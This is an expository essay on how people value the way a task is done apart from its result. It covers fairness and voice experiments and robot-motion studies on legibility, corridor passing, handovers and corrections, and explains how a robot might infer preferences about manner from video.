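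In the second game, a random draw made the offer. Bolton and colleagues compared an unbiased draw with a biased one and looked at how people responded when the draw came out with a lopsided offer. They took a lopsided offer more readily from an unbiased draw than from a biased one. By that point the draw was over and the money on the table was the same, so the only difference was how the offer had come about. It is hard to see how the hope of better treatment could explain this. A random draw learns nothing from a refusal and has no character that the responder could be judging. (Refusing is also expensive, so these are choices with a price and not just opinions.)

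Bolton and colleagues conclude, however, that fairness of procedure and fairness of result are distinct but linked, because lack of bias makes both a procedure and a division of money acceptable. None of the existing models of fairness and reciprocity predicted what they found.

Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2008) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposing is the better role, so they varied players' chances of getting it to test how much having a chance matters. Players with a 1 per cent chance accepted more often than players with no chance, and the offers they received were lower.

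A chance that small is worth almost nothing in money. If it applied independently in each of the twenty rounds, about 82 per cent of people would never get to propose. Partners were anonymous and changed at random between rounds, so a player couldn't use a refusal to earn better offers from the same person later. But the small chance meant that the rules no longer shut anybody out. In a later version, players even accepted extremely unequal chances within a round if the chances evened out over the whole session.

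Results still matter a great deal in such games, and one experiment allows a rough comparison. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, looked at how people respond to an offer of 2 points out of 10. Only the proposer's alternative varied:

| What the proposer could have offered instead | Share who refused the 2 points |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 44 per cent |
| 8 points | 27 per cent |
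| 2 points (no real choice) | 18 per cent |
| 0 points | 9 per cent |

The responder stands to receive 2 points in every row, yet the refusal rate varies by a factor of five. As in Sen's fruit basket example, the meaning of a choice depends on the options the chooser passed over. The third row shows that the result matters too. When the proposer had no choice, 18 per cent still refused, and they must have been objecting to the division itself. The refusal rate was 26 percentage points higher when the proposer had passed over an even split.

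The strictest check of this kind compared whole procedures for dividing money. Participants made decisions under several procedures, stated what they expected the other side to do, and then said which procedure they wanted. When their decisions and expectations were the same under every procedure, they expected the same money from each and should have been indifferent if they cared only about the money. They were still willing to pay for one procedure over another. Most often they preferred a single set of rules to a coin flip between two, so they were not simply choosing whichever procedure looked most even-handed.

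### Being heard after the decision

Most decisions that affect people at work are made by someone else, who may or may not ask for their opinion. Psychologists call the chance to give an opinion "voice". Voice usually makes people think a decision is fairer. This may be because they hope to influence the decision, or because they value being heard.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, separated the procedure from its result by varying whether and when students could give their opinion on a work target set by an experimenter. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter fixed the target, some gave it afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and some never gave it. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who didn't speak at all. The students' sense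 of control over the decision accounted for only part of the benefit of giving an opinion.

Because of the timing, the students couldn't have hoped that speaking would get them a better target this time. They could still have expected some later benefit, since an experimenter who asks for their views may also be kinder for the rest of the session. Lind and Tyler had proposed in 1988 that people take voice as a sign of their standing in a group, and standing is useful as well as pleasant. The students also rated fairness without having to give up money for a hearing, so the result can't be put on the same scale as the price of control.

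Some later findings narrow down what people value about voice. *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory study with 100 undergraduates, varied whether they had the opportunity to speak and recorded whether they did. Having the opportunity predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but speaking did not. The Swiss comparison fits with this, since it concerns the right to vote and not the act of voting. Having more influence doesn't necessarily make people more satisfied, either. In an experiment on performance targets, Lindquist found that people were more satisfied with a hard target, and with the task, when they could voice an opinion about the target, but not when they could vote on it.

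One finding casts some doubt on the idea that people value voice for itself. Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997), in *How Do I Judge My Outcome When I Do Not Know the Outcome of Others?*, varied both the procedure and what participants knew about another person's payment. A fair procedure made participants happier with their own payment when they didn't know what the other person had received. When they did know, they judged their payment by comparing the two, and the procedure made much less difference. This suggests that people sometimes use a procedure as evidence about whether the result is fair, and stop relying on it when they can judge that directly. In those cases they still care about results, though they are judging the current one rather than expecting better ones later.

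The answer also depends on what researchers ask people to judge. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) summarize earlier research as showing that the fairness of the result matters more for how satisfied people are with it, while the fairness of the procedure matters more for what they think of the institution that made the decision. In a study by Tyler, Rasinski and McGraw (1985), the fairness of results explained almost twice as much of the variation in people's satisfaction with what they got as the fairness of procedures did.

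Brockner and Wiesenfeld found, across 45 samples, that procedures affected people's reactions more when the result was bad or unfair than when it was good. Employees who are refused a raise, for example, will want to know how the firm decided, while those who get one may not care much. An experiment that tests only good results would therefore tend to find a smaller effect of procedure than one that tests bad results.

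### Watching the work

The procedures so far were about who decides and by what rule. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, studied the effect of letting customers see a service working for them, which is closer to how a task is carried out. They built a simulated travel website on which 266 people searched for the same flights. Some got their results at once. The others waited between 10 and 60 seconds and saw either a plain progress bar or one with a changing list of the airlines being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone got the same list of flights and prices.

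People then rated the service on a seven-point scale with questions such as whether it was of high quality and how much they would pay for it. Among those who had to wait, the average was 5.36 with the list and 4.96 without it. The gap is a little under half a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw the list would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 63 per cent of the time. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew longer, with or without the list, so visible effort made up for only some of the delay.

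In a second experiment, 118 people ran the same search on two competing sites, one instant and one slow, and then chose between them. They could see that the results matched.

| Wait on the slow site | Chose it when the work was visible | Chose it with only a progress bar |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 60 seconds | 63 per cent | 23 per cent |

The difference between the columns is strong evidence that visibility matters. The evidence that most people would rather wait is weaker. If the four groups were about the same size, each had around thirty people, and a majority at least that large in favor of waiting would occur by chance about one time in ten even if people were evenly split. More than a third of those who saw the work still preferred the instant site.

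These experiments are also the least successful at excluding an interest in later results. Someone who watches a site search a long list of airlines may reasonably think it will find a cheaper fare next time, even though it found the same fares today, and a question about quality invites that thought. Buell and Norton argue instead that people feel the service has made an effort for them and want to return the favour. They ran a third experiment to separate this explanation from the extra information and credibility that the list might provide. A fifth varied how good the results were, since visible effort may do little for a service that finds nothing useful.

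### Household and workplace tasks

Bartling and colleagues found that people gave up about a seventh of a result, on average, to get the procedure they liked. That average is for one kind of procedure and may not apply to others. The figure from the quiz bets, which tested something very similar, was 8 to 15 per cent. The other findings can't confirm or correct the estimate, because a fairness rating, a refusal rate and a willingness to wait half a minute have no common unit. The stakes were also small compared with those of many real decisions, such as choosing a nursing home.

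Some of the procedures have close counterparts at home and at work. A man who needs help getting dressed may want to choose his own shirt even if his carer would have picked the same one. A flatmate who loses a fair draw may clean the oven without complaint. A nurse may take a run of night shifts better if the ward manager asked her about the rota, even if it was already final. The experiments give good reason to expect a real preference in such cases. People will give up something for it, although a bad enough result can outweigh it.

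These experiments offer much less evidence about physical work. Sugden and Wang complain that research on procedural fairness covers too narrow a range of procedures, and hardly any of it concerns path, speed, force or the order of steps. The studies of visible effort come closest, but the customers in them watched a list on a screen. We can't infer from people's preference for making their own decisions how strongly they feel about someone slamming cupboard doors.

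The experiments also deliberately exclude the practical reasons behind most household rules, such as the rule to dust the shelves before mopping the floor. People could therefore show only a small effect in such an experiment and still care strongly about how everyday tasks are done, perhaps mostly because of dirt, breakages and risk.

Most of these experiments also lasted a single session, so they don't show how preferences about a procedure change with repetition, whereas people make beds and stack shelves hundreds of times. A list of airlines may be mildly entertaining for thirty seconds on the first visit, but people might not choose to wait for it on the fiftieth. Other procedures might become more important with repetition. For example, a manager who never asks for employees' views is easier to forgive in the first week than in the third year.

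Finally, the people in these experiments knew which procedure they were getting, or at least thought they did. None of the experiments tested whether someone would prefer one way of doing a task even if nobody would ever find out how it was done, so they don't show that the procedure matters apart from anyone's experience of it. This matters in practice because Buell and Norton's travel site only played an animation during the wait and wasn't searching for anything. Customers were willing to wait a minute for the appearance of work, so a service that wanted their approval could get it without doing the work.

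## Experiments with people on how a robot should move

A robot can reach for the same cup by two different paths in the same number of seconds, so researchers can keep the result of a physical task fixed and vary only the movement. Studies of procedural fairness have mostly not done this. Researchers can then ask people what they thought of the robot and measure what people did while it moved, such as how soon they started their own part of the job, though the answers and measurements don't always agree.

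### How an onlooker guesses the goal

Legibility has the most exact theory of all the qualities people might want in a robot's movement. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished legibility, which is how readily an onlooker can infer the goal from the movement, from predictability, which is how well the movement matches what she would expect if she already knew the goal. Suppose two cups stand side by side and a robot arm reaches for the one on the right. The predictable movement goes straight there, but at first it looks much like a straight reach for the left cup. A legible movement swings out further to the right than it needs to, so the onlooker can soon rule out the left cup.

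The theory assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Say the arm started at S and is now at Q. C is the cost of the path it has taken so far, for example its length, and V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to goal G. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the onlooker's probability for each goal as

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) · [exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] · P(G)

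where P(G) is how likely she thought the goal was beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The fraction compares reaching G by way of the path so far with reaching it by the cheapest path from the start. A goal is therefore probable if the arm's movement has been a sensible way of getting there.

With the two cups, most of the formula drops out. If both cups seemed equally likely and were equally costly to reach from the start, only the remaining costs matter, because the cost already spent is the same for both. Suppose the remaining cost is 1 for the right cup and 3 for the left. The probability of the right cup is then

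e^(−1) / (e^(−1) + e^(−3)) = 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.050) = 0.88

If the remaining costs are equal, the probability is 0.5, however far the arm has already moved.

A movement's legibility score is the average probability of the true goal G* over the whole movement, with more weight on early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A simple choice for the weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the length of the movement. For example, if an onlooker checks a three-second reach after 0, 1 and 2 seconds, the weights are 3, 2 and 1. A straight reach that gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.88 would score 0.56, while a reach that swings outwards and gives 0.5, 0.88 and 0.88 would score 0.69. The weight is zero at the final moment, so a reward based on the final image can't measure legibility.

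A progress score doesn't measure legibility either. It depends on how close the arm is to the right cup, whereas legibility depends on how much closer the arm is to the right cup than to the left one. The outward swing is also a detour, so a raw progress score would tend to favour the straight reach. Yet expressing legibility as a reward takes little memory. In this theory the probability depends only on where the arm started and where it is now, so a Markov reward can score it at each step, as long as the state includes the time.

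Dragan and Srinivasa tested the theory online. People watched a video of a reach and stopped it as soon as they knew the goal. On a scale that rewarded early correct answers, the legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The type of movement explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in these scores. For HERB, the real robot in the test, the two movements were already similar in theory, with legibility scores of 0.67 and 0.63.

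The larger problem was the cost C. Other participants rated how well a movement matched their expectations. They found the direct path more predictable for a simulated dot and for a human arm, but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One person expected it to grasp the bottle from above, another to move one joint at a time, and a third to push against the other object. A robot that uses a single idea of efficiency can't move as everyone expects if people's ideas of efficiency differ.

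Exaggerating a robot's movement also makes its goal clearer only up to a point. In a test with 297 usable responses, legibility rose and then levelled off as Dragan and Srinivasa let the path become less efficient. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the first half of an extremely exaggerated movement were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object. Other researchers have since found that straight movements can express intent as well as exaggerated ones, or better, depending partly on how humanlike the robot is.

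Legibility can also conflict with care. When an obstacle is near the path, the most legible movement may pass closer to it than people expect, because that makes the robot's goal clearer. For example, a robot could swing a full cup nearer to a laptop to show which plate it is heading for.

### Making tea with a robot

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot rather than watch it on video. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant collected ingredients that depended on the colour, so it helped to know early which cup the robot was reaching for. Each person did the task with legible motion, with predictable motion, and with functional motion, which reaches the cup without collisions but may twist and turn. All the movements took the same amount of time. The test was the third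 of four orders, when the cups stood close together.

| Measure | Legible motion compared with predictable motion |
|---|---|
| Time until the participant identified the cup | 33 per cent shorter on average, and shorter for 17 of 18 people |
| Total time for the order | No significant difference on average, but shorter for 15 of 18 people |
| Ratings of fluency, trust, comfort and so on | Mostly a little higher, but not significantly |
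| Choice between all three motions | 12 of 18 people preferred the legible one |

The second row probably understates the benefit. If the motion made no difference to total time, 15 or more of the 18 people would be faster with the legible version only about four times in a thousand. The saving was small because some participants who guessed the cup early then slowed down to look back at the robot and check.

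Functional motion did much worse. People took longer to identify the cup and to finish the whole order, and they rated the robot lower on every scale. But the experimenters had generated several functional movements and used the least legible one, so this shows how badly such a robot can do rather than how it usually does. Still, this motion slowed the person working alongside the robot, even though the robot's own part of the task had the same result and took the same time in every condition.

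In the first order, the cups stood far apart, and legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion because a straight reach already made the goal clear. People seem to benefit from legible motion when they need to know something that the robot's movement can show them. Their safety ratings were the same for both kinds of motion.

Another weakness of the ratings is that participants tended to call the legible motion more predictable as well, and some wrongly described the direct motion as inefficient. Dragan and colleagues think people rationalize, believing they would have expected whichever motion is easiest to work with. Their evidence is a follow-up in which 16 people compared videos without having to guess anything and chose the direct motion about 70 per cent of the time. People who praise a robot for moving "naturally" or "efficiently" may only mean that it was helpful.

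Participants also disagreed. One liked the functional motion best, and a couple of them rated it the most intelligent, perhaps because its wandering looked like a search. More extroverted participants were less likely to prefer the legible motion, but with a sample of 18, that correlation may well not replicate.

Legible motion can also reduce the effort people spend steering a robot. In shared control, the user guides an arm while software estimates which object she wants and helps her reach it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a version in which the arm moves in a way that shows the software's current estimate. Users who can see that the estimate is right can stop steering sooner. Their effort fell by 27 per cent in a study with a physical robot and by 47 per cent in simulation, though it varied considerably from person to person.

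### Passing people in corridors

Someone who meets a robot in a corridor needs to know which side it will pass on. The robot's destination is usually obvious and matters little to her. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) reports two studies of such encounters, with 45 people each. The participants walked up and down a corridor to put stickers on a pad at each end, while a robot came the other way.

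In the first study, some versions of the robot moved to make their destination clear, and others to make clear which side they would pass on. People walked more smoothly when the robot signalled its side, particularly if it could change sides in response to them. They also found it more competent and less tiring to deal with. What counts as legible therefore depends on the situation, and a robot that shows its destination early may be giving people in a corridor information they don't need.

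The second study looked at distraction. Goyal and colleagues use a formula much like the one for the two cups, but divide each cost by a number λ that represents inattention. With costs of 1 and 3, the probability of the more likely intention is 0.88 when λ is 1, about 0.62 when λ is 4, and close to 0.5 when λ is very large. A person who isn't paying attention should therefore benefit little from legible motion. In the experiment, though, it still helped distracted people walk smoothly, but their ratings didn't consistently show a benefit. A researcher who had used only questionnaires could have concluded that how the robot passed them hardly mattered to these people.

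Politeness in a corridor also involves speed and distance. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 people walk towards an oncoming robot five times each. The robot moved at 1.4 metres per second for half of them and at 2.8 for the other half. On a scale from 1 to 5, comfort averaged 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher.

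That gap had closed by the end. On the first pass the averages were 4.25 and 3.44, and on the fifth they were both 3.81. Neither group's trend was statistically significant, and with 16 people in each group it may be noise. But it is also what we would see if people got used to the fast robot, so a preference measured at a first meeting may not last. (Most of the participants already knew mobile robots, which makes them a poor guide to how a nervous stranger would react.)

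Comfort rose steeply as the closest distance increased to about half a metre, then levelled off. The sideways gap at the moment of passing had no significant relation to comfort, although average comfort was highest at gaps between about 0.75 and 1 metre. In an earlier, more tightly controlled experiment, Neggers and colleagues had found that comfort kept rising with the sideways gap, so findings differ on whether more room is always better.

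The right moment to move aside also depends on distance. In *Look Further* (2026), a study of robots in residential buildings, ten people met a robot controlled by a hidden operator. They preferred the robot to move from the middle of the corridor to the side, rather than simply stop or follow another pattern. When it moved aside at 6 metres, they felt that it had come uncomfortably close. At 10 metres, some were confused, perhaps because they didn't connect the movement with themselves. The designers settled on 8 metres. With so few people this is a rough estimate, but it fits the finding that exaggerated reaches confuse onlookers, since a signal that is too early or too strong can be hard to understand.

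People riding along with a robot also disagree about which path is most comfortable. In *Comfort and Sickness while Virtually Aboard an Autonomous Telepresence Robot* (2021), participants experienced several paths from a robot's point of view. They complained most about turns, especially fast ones, and turns also most influenced which path they chose as the most comfortable. But they liked different turns, so a robot designed around their average rating would move in a way that some of them dislike.

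### Handing things over

A handover needs closer coordination because the robot and the person briefly hold the object at the same time. *R2HandoverSim* (2026) tested whether methods that succeed more often in simulation also feel better to the person receiving the object. People rated each method from 1 to 5 after a series of real handovers.

| Method | Success in simulation | Comfort | Perceived safety |
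|---|---|---|---|
| Contact-Handover | 66.2 per cent | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| FC-Handover | 59.6 per cent | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Contact-Handover had the second-highest success rate of the methods tested and the fewest safety failures in simulation, at 3.6 per cent. People still rated it lowest for comfort, and lowest for safety because of the intrusive way it grasped objects. A common remedy for unsafe behaviour is to add a safety check to the test for success, but here a robot could pass both and still be the one people trusted least. Some of the real handovers may have failed and lowered the ratings, so the comparison isn't purely about how the robot carried out the task.

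In *Intent-Handover* (2025), 30 people used a handover system that communicated what it was about to do and chose its grip to suit how they would use the object. They rated its safety at 6.1 out of 7, against 4.7 and 3.9 for two reduced versions. Part of the system's appeal is the result, because an object is less useful if it arrives the wrong way round. A longer goal condition could cover the object's orientation, but not whether the person knew what the system was about to do.

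People also change the outcome by helping the robot. In *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025), participants handing objects to a robot often adjusted the object at the last moment so that the robot could grip it well. The robot's success rate therefore depended partly on their help.

### Pushing the arm

Rating a robot takes little effort, but correcting it by hand takes more. Someone who sees a robot arm carrying her coffee towards her laptop can push the arm around the laptop. If the cup would have reached the plate either way, she has made an effort only to change how the robot carries it. A physical correction like this is a small-scale version of the experiments in which people gave up money for a procedure they preferred.

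Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain how a robot can learn from such a push. The usual approach starts with a list of features φ, such as the tilt of the cup or whether it is above the laptop, and assumes that the person's reward for each state is a weighted sum θ · φ, whose weights θ the robot has to estimate. The robot treats the person as roughly rational, so that she is more likely to produce a path with a higher total reward, with probability proportional to the exponential of that total.

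Suppose the robot's planned path has the cup above the laptop for two steps, and she pushes the robot onto a path that avoids the laptop. If she cares about the laptop, with a weight of −1 per step, she would choose the second path over the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88. If she doesn't care, the probability is 0.5. Starting from even odds, one push raises the probability that she cares to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.5), or about 0.64, and a second push on another occasion raises it to about 0.76. These estimates are cautious because a person who didn't care would hardly bother to push. A model that included the effort of pushing would raise the probability more after each push.

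The method depends on the list of features. If the list includes tilt but not the laptop, the robot will attribute the push to tilt and may learn the wrong preference. Mehta and Losey therefore train a neural network that needs no list. The network learns to give the person's corrected movement a higher reward than slight variations on it, and it learns from full demonstrations and rankings in the same way. In their user study, people preferred working with robots that learned by this method, and the robots' movements came closer to what the people had intended.

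However, not every push reveals a preference about how the robot should move. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), people supervised a robot that put shapes into holes. In some conditions, the robot would have put the shape in the right place in only 25 per cent of trials if nobody had intervened, so a correction might have served only to prevent a failure. We can treat a push as evidence of how someone wants the robot to move only if we know the robot would have finished the task without it.

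People may also give a robot less feedback as they go on working with it, according to earlier findings cited in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own study, participants made pizzas with a robot that passed them ingredients. They could press a button to approve or reject what the robot did, and the robot also learned how they wanted the work done from the choices they made in their own part of the job. In simulations, the robot estimated people's preferences better when it used both sources. The results with real participants suggested the same.

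### Time and effort

A robot can move in a way people prefer without slowing the task down. When people worked next to a robot that adapted its movements to theirs, they finished the task 5.57 per cent faster than with a standard robot. They also felt safer and more comfortable, and the distance between them and the robot was 15.1 per cent greater. In a shared workspace, a robot that keeps out of the person's way saves both of them from waiting.

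In other cases, making people more comfortable takes the robot longer, and people care about time too. In the corridor experiment, slowing the robot from 2.8 to 1.4 metres per second doubled its travel time and raised average comfort by about half a point out of 5. Goyal and colleagues mention earlier work in which people found a robot inefficient when it made a very wide detour around them. People who handed objects to a robot also noticed its timing, and praised it because they "didn't have to wait too long".

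But nobody in these experiments had to wait longer for the movement they liked, so the results don't show how much longer people would wait for a clear reach or a comfortable pass. The tea experiment deliberately avoided this trade-off by making all the movements take the same time. Buell and Norton's customers did face such a trade-off, but they were waiting for a website rather than a robot.

A robot designer needs that exchange rate. Candon and colleagues write the shared reward as

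R = R_goal + γ R_pref

where R_goal covers the task and R_pref covers how people want the work done. (This γ is not the discount factor.) People's feedback tells the robot what belongs in R_pref, but the designers set γ, which decides how much it counts against the task. They also assume that the two parts don't conflict. That works if someone only minds which ingredient the robot passes first, but not if she wants it to slow down near her hands while R_goal pays it to hurry.

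## What a recording of a person reveals about manner

People balance finishing a task against comfort whenever they do a chore, but a video doesn't show why they do it the way they do. This limits what a designer can learn from video about how to strike that balance. Someone filmed carrying a full cup slowly across a kitchen has spent extra seconds on it, but she may like to do things slowly, she may be worried about the floor, or her shoulder may hurt.

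What a slow carry reveals about her depends on what it cost her. Suppose she can go slowly or fast, and the probability of each is proportional to exp(value − effort), much like the formula that Mehta and Losey's robots use to interpret a push. Effort covers everything that makes a way of carrying costly to her, including time. Going slowly costs 6 and going fast costs 4. If she only wants the cup on the plate, both ways are equally valuable and only the effort matters:

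P(slow) = e^(−6) / (e^(−6) + e^(−4)) = 0.12

If she also gives slowness itself a value of 4, the slow carry comes to 4 − 6 = −2, and

P(slow) = e^(−2) / (e^(−2) + e^(−4)) = 0.88

One slow carry therefore favours the second reading by 7.4 to 1. An observer who began with even odds would now be 88 per cent sure that she values slowness. An observer who began by assuming that only one person in ten values slowness would be 45 per cent sure.

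Suppose instead that going slowly takes less effort than going fast, at 4 against 6, perhaps because the cup is heavy. Someone who wants only the outcome then goes slowly with probability 0.88, and someone who values slowness does so almost always. The ratio falls to 1.13. Ten slow carries, if she chose independently each time, would favour the reading that she values slowness by only about 3.5 to 1. (A single fast carry would be much more informative, since it is 48 times as likely from someone who doesn't care about slowness.) So if people prefer the way of doing a task that is also easiest for them, videos of them doing it contain hardly any evidence of the preference.

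A deeper problem is that a woman's choice in the model depends only on value minus effort. A woman who values slowness at 4 and needs 6 units of effort to go slowly behaves exactly like one who doesn't value it and needs 2. Both go slowly with probability 0.88, and no number of recordings of that choice can distinguish them. An observer has to know from another source how hard each way of carrying is for her.

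### An empty cup

She may instead go slowly only to avoid spilling. On this third reading, slowness is worth 4 to her while there is water in the cup and nothing otherwise. With a full cup, she behaves just like someone who values slowness for itself, so telling the two apart requires a video of her carrying an empty cup rather than more videos of full ones.

| What she cares about | Probability of going slowly with a full cup | Probability of going slowly with an empty cup |
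|---|---|---|
| Only the cup on the plate | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Slowness itself | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Not spilling | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Suppose the three readings start out equally likely and she carries the full cup slowly. If she then hurries with the empty one, the probability that she was guarding against spills rises to 79 per cent. If she is slow again, the probability that she values slowness itself rises to 87 per cent.

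A person who carries cups slowly in a video may be trying not to spill, or may be avoiding sudden movements because someone nearby dislikes them. A robot that learns the wrong explanation will either creep across the room with empty cups or rush them past someone who dislikes sudden movements. The two explanations call for different rewards, since only the first is about spills.

The comparison assumes equal effort in both videos, but an empty cup is lighter and needs less attention. A waiter who has carried full cups all day may also carry an empty one slowly out of habit. Other reasons for slowing down need different comparisons. If she slowed down for someone typing at the table, a video of her passing the same table with nobody there would be more useful than one with an empty cup. A large collection of clips contains such pairs only by luck unless somebody films them on purpose, although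 some methods search many demonstrations for whatever people keep fixed.

### Infants who copy an odd action

Psychologists have tested whether infants consider a person's circumstances when they copy her. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands resting on the table, while others saw her using both hands to hold a blanket around herself, as if she were cold. When the infants played with the lamp a week later, 69 per cent of those who had seen her hands free copied the head touch, compared with 21 per cent of those who had seen her hands occupied, as Király, Csibra and Gergely recount in *Beyond rational imitation*. All the infants also used their hands, so those who copied her weren't simply unaware of an easier way.

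The choice model gives a natural interpretation. When the adult's hands are busy, using her head is the easiest way to light the lamp, so the head touch shows only that she wants it lit. When her hands are free, using her head takes extra effort, so she presumably had some reason for it. Gergely and colleagues explained the result along these lines and called it rational imitation.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed a simpler explanation, that infants may not notice the head touch because they are looking at the strange sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket. They first repeated the two original conditions, with 14 infants in each, and got similar results (71 and 29 per cent copied the head touch). With another 15 infants, the adult wrapped herself up before a five-minute warm-up game and played without using her hands,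 at first by kicking the ball. These infants had even more evidence that her hands were unavailable, so on the rational account few of them should have copied her. But 73 per cent did, perhaps because the blanket no longer distracted them.

The opposite test was less successful. When the adult had her hands free but put two red smiley faces on the table beside her, 53 per cent of 15 infants copied the head touch. This rate fell between the two original results and was not significantly different from either.

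Király and colleagues replied with a further experiment on 69 infants, varying whether the adult addressed the infant. When she called the infant's name and made eye contact, infants again copied significantly more when her hands were free than when they were occupied. When infants only watched the action from about two metres away, the difference was not significant, although infants in all groups watched her for about the same time. If the blanket alone explained the effect, it should have appeared in both conditions. Király and colleagues also concede that the original explanation was practically unfalsifiable, since both copying and not copying counted as evidence that infants reason about efficiency.

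They now propose that infants treat an action addressed to them as a lesson. If part of the action has no obvious practical reason, such as using the head when the hands are free, infants take it to be part of what they are supposed to learn. But the infants didn't copy her exact movement. Of the 28 who imitated her, only three touched the lamp with the forehead, while others used the mouth, nose or cheek or just brought their heads close. They seem to have learned to use their heads rather than to follow a particular path. A similar ambiguity arises when a robot watches someone carry a cup slowly, because the point could be the speed, keeping the cup level or the exact route.

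This reply shows that being addressed matters, but it does not explain the most awkward result from Beisert and colleagues. The adult who had worn the blanket throughout the game had the same good reason to use her head, so infants should have ignored that detail under the new account too.

Paulus and colleagues offer another explanation, based on posture. Infants usually rest their hands on the table when they lean forward, so they may find it easier to copy an adult whose hands are also on the table. That doesn't explain why they copied the wrapped-up adult either, and Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that the findings behind it have other explanations. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reports two later studies with 63 children,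 in which 50 and 42 per cent copied the head touch, with no significant difference between visible and covered hands. The experimenters didn't hint at why they had covered their hands, which may have made the constraint harder to notice. One of the groups also had only ten children, so the studies could easily have missed a moderate difference.

So it is uncertain whether infants weigh an adult's effort against her purpose at all. There is better evidence that it matters whether the adult is addressing them. This is relevant to robots because most videos of people doing chores are not lessons. Someone filming a cooking course chooses what to show and may slow down at the important step, but someone wearing a head camera while washing up isn't trying to teach, and an odd movement may be a fumble or a way to avoid using a sore thumb. If Király and colleagues are right, even infants learn less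 from watching actions that aren't meant to teach them.

### When the movement looks like the goal

In *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) asked 128 adults what a cartoon character was trying to do as he jumped, slid left, came back, jumped, slid right and so on. For 26 of them, the scene also contained coloured balls and boxes, and the same movements sorted the balls by colour. All 26 said that he meant to sort the balls, and none mentioned the movements as his aim. Of the other 102, who saw no objects, 50 said that he simply meant to move in that way.

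The viewers who named only the movements as Tim's goal meant their answer. When Schachner and Carey showed them what Tim did next, 84 per cent expected him to continue the pattern. In a second experiment, a machine pushed Tim through the same movements while he slept, and none of 30 viewers thought the movements were his goal.

A third experiment is close to the problem of the two carries. Tim held a star and hopped towards a box with a star on it. When he went straight towards it, none of 30 viewers thought that hopping was the point. When he hopped towards the box, away from it and towards it again, 12 of 30 thought so. The path changed what people thought he wanted, even though the last frames were the same. On other paths with some hopping back, at least a third of viewers also thought that hopping was the point.

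Schachner and Carey explain this pattern with the mathematics of competing hypotheses. A person could want to make any of an enormous number of movements for its own sake, so each one is unlikely in advance. Suppose an observer gives even odds to "he wants to reach the box" and "he wants to move in some particular way", and the second explanation covers a thousand equally likely movements. A straight path to the box fits the first explanation but only one of the thousand movements in the second, so the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the box. Observers conclude that the movement itself is the goal only if it looks intentional and no ordinary goal explains it.

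This is a sensible way to reason, but in household videos it favors external goals. Nearly every chore has an obvious one, and if the person's manner serves it well, an observer has no reason to look for another explanation. Even if the manner looks inefficient, people may supply a practical reason. When Tim moved through an empty scene, about a third of the viewers still assumed he had an external goal, such as reaching or seeing something outside the picture. People who watch someone carry something slowly will therefore probably assume that the person is trying not to spill it, and they will usually be right.

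People can care how a task is done even when the result is the same. Király and colleagues point out that many societies insist on knives and forks, even though eating with your hands is much easier and children everywhere prefer it. The plate ends up empty either way. A visitor who didn't know the custom could learn from a video that people go to extra trouble, but would have to guess whether the reason was hygiene, hot food or manners. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* summarizes evidence that young children mostly copy how an action is done when its goal is unclear, such as when a hand reaches towards a bare table rather than towards a dot on it.

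### What the camera doesn't record

Inferring anything from a person's effort requires an estimate of that effort, which a camera doesn't measure. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (McCarthy, Tan and colleagues, 2024) lists force, action labels and proprioceptive information (the body's own sense of its position and movement) among the things missing from video. For a reward, it matters whether the information is missing from only the last frame or from the entire recording.

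| Kind of conduct | Visible in the last frame | Visible only in the whole video | Visible in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | A spill, a broken plate, a knife left near the edge | The cup passing over a laptop or close to somebody's hand | A grip that is nearly too hard, a handle that is too hot |
| Polite | A place left free for someone else | Who got a cup first, who had to wait, a flinch | Unease that someone hides, the noise of a cupboard door |
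| Cheap | How much soap or paper is gone | Time taken, detours, repeated attempts | Muscular effort, energy, wear |
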